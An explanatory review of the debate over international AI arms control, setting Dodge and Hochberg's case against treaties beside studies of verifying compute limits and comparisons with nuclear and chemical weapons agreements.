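*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the Chinese government wants AI agreements because it intends to break them, knowing that American courts and agencies would make American companies comply. The paper also argues that China wants them because it is behind in AI models and chips and gains if everyone else slows down. It cites Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet record on arms control and China's conduct under trade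 agreements.

They also think inspection would fail because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, leaving inspectors nothing to count. They conclude that chip-hours, model weights and engineering talent are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. Instead, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for as long as it can. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing most of this argument.

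Dodge and Hochberg are right that a country that is behind would gain from a rule that only its rival obeyed, but their historical cases are less uniform than they suggest. The Soviet Union lied about biological weapons for years, but seismic evidence did not support the American charge that it was breaking the limit on nuclear tests. Dodge and Hochberg also say that other countries knew of Germany's violations and lacked the will to act, a problem that better inspections would not have solved.

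Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips, requires much of the information that they say a treaty could not obtain. American officials would have to know where the chips go and who rents them. Dodge and Hochberg report alleged smuggling through Singapore, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

The most detailed reply on feasibility comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider rules on thousands of advanced chips running for months and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

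- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

If the six methods were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 0.88). The last three alone would have a 66% chance. That difference matters because the first three need substantial research, and a country could probably get around today's versions. The last three could start sooner, but a government might defeat two of them at once by frightening its engineers into silence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, concluding that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

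These replies work better for limits on computing than for limits on behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), the banned Soviet SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights give off no such signal to show whether it will obey orders. Computing leaves more evidence, because a data centre uses electricity and its owner has to buy chips. Baker and colleagues add that even if inspectors can confirm that a run stayed below a limit on operations, someone still has to show that the limit makes people safer.

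Others think the main obstacle is political rather than technical. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* notes that many people also doubted New START could be verified, and blames a lack of political will for the absence of AI arms control. Panda and McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) likewise finds that politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technology did. China has not yet had an AI limit to comply with. The dialogue it agreed to with the United States in September 2026 has no inspections or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure.

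### Copies, efficiency, companies and civilian use

AI is harder to define than a warship or a missile, partly because a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum in 2023, and Lamberth and Scharre report that other developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 within 14 months. A limit on how many models a country may own would therefore have little effect.

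Arms control faced a similar copying problem with bacteria and weapon designs. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Those buyers still needed factories and years of work, whereas a copied model runs as soon as someone has enough chips. Limits on AI therefore have to apply mostly before or during training. Scher and colleagues make one exception for models that are already public. They accept that nobody can stop people from using these, so their draft limits how much post-training anyone may do on them.

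Improving efficiency also has a precedent, because a fixed number of warheads became more dangerous as missiles became more accurate. A warhead's ability to destroy a silo is roughly proportional to

yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Halving a missile's miss distance has the same effect as making the explosion eight times as large. The treaties that counted launchers and warheads did not limit accuracy, but missile designers needed flight tests to confirm an improvement, and rivals could watch many of those tests. An AI company can test a better training method inside a building, then use it on chips it already owns. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted more efficient centrifuges, which inspectors could see and count, but a restriction on better algorithms would give inspectors no such object to check.

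Private ownership is another difference. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, notes that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while companies build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate. The chemical treaty is a closer parallel than the nuclear ones. Its negotiators worked with chemical companies, governments tried out inspections at factories before signing, and the treaty has an annex on protecting confidential information. But a chemical company reveals fairly little by declaring its annual tonnage, while a detailed log of an AI company's computing jobs could reveal its research plans. Governments may also know less about AI models than the companies do, so a country could unknowingly file a false declaration.

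AI, chemicals and uranium all have civilian uses. For uranium, negotiators could use the physical gap between power-station fuel and weapons-grade material. AI has no equivalent gap, because companies sell their most capable general models to the public. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

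The draft treaty on the book's website treats civilian use without regard to its purpose. Under Article II, the agency would assume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to create superintelligence. The chemical treaty, by contrast, allows a factory to make thousands of tonnes of a poison if it can show a peaceful use. MIRI chose its limits so that most household and personal computing would stay below them, but a company that wanted to train a large model for medical research would have no such protection.
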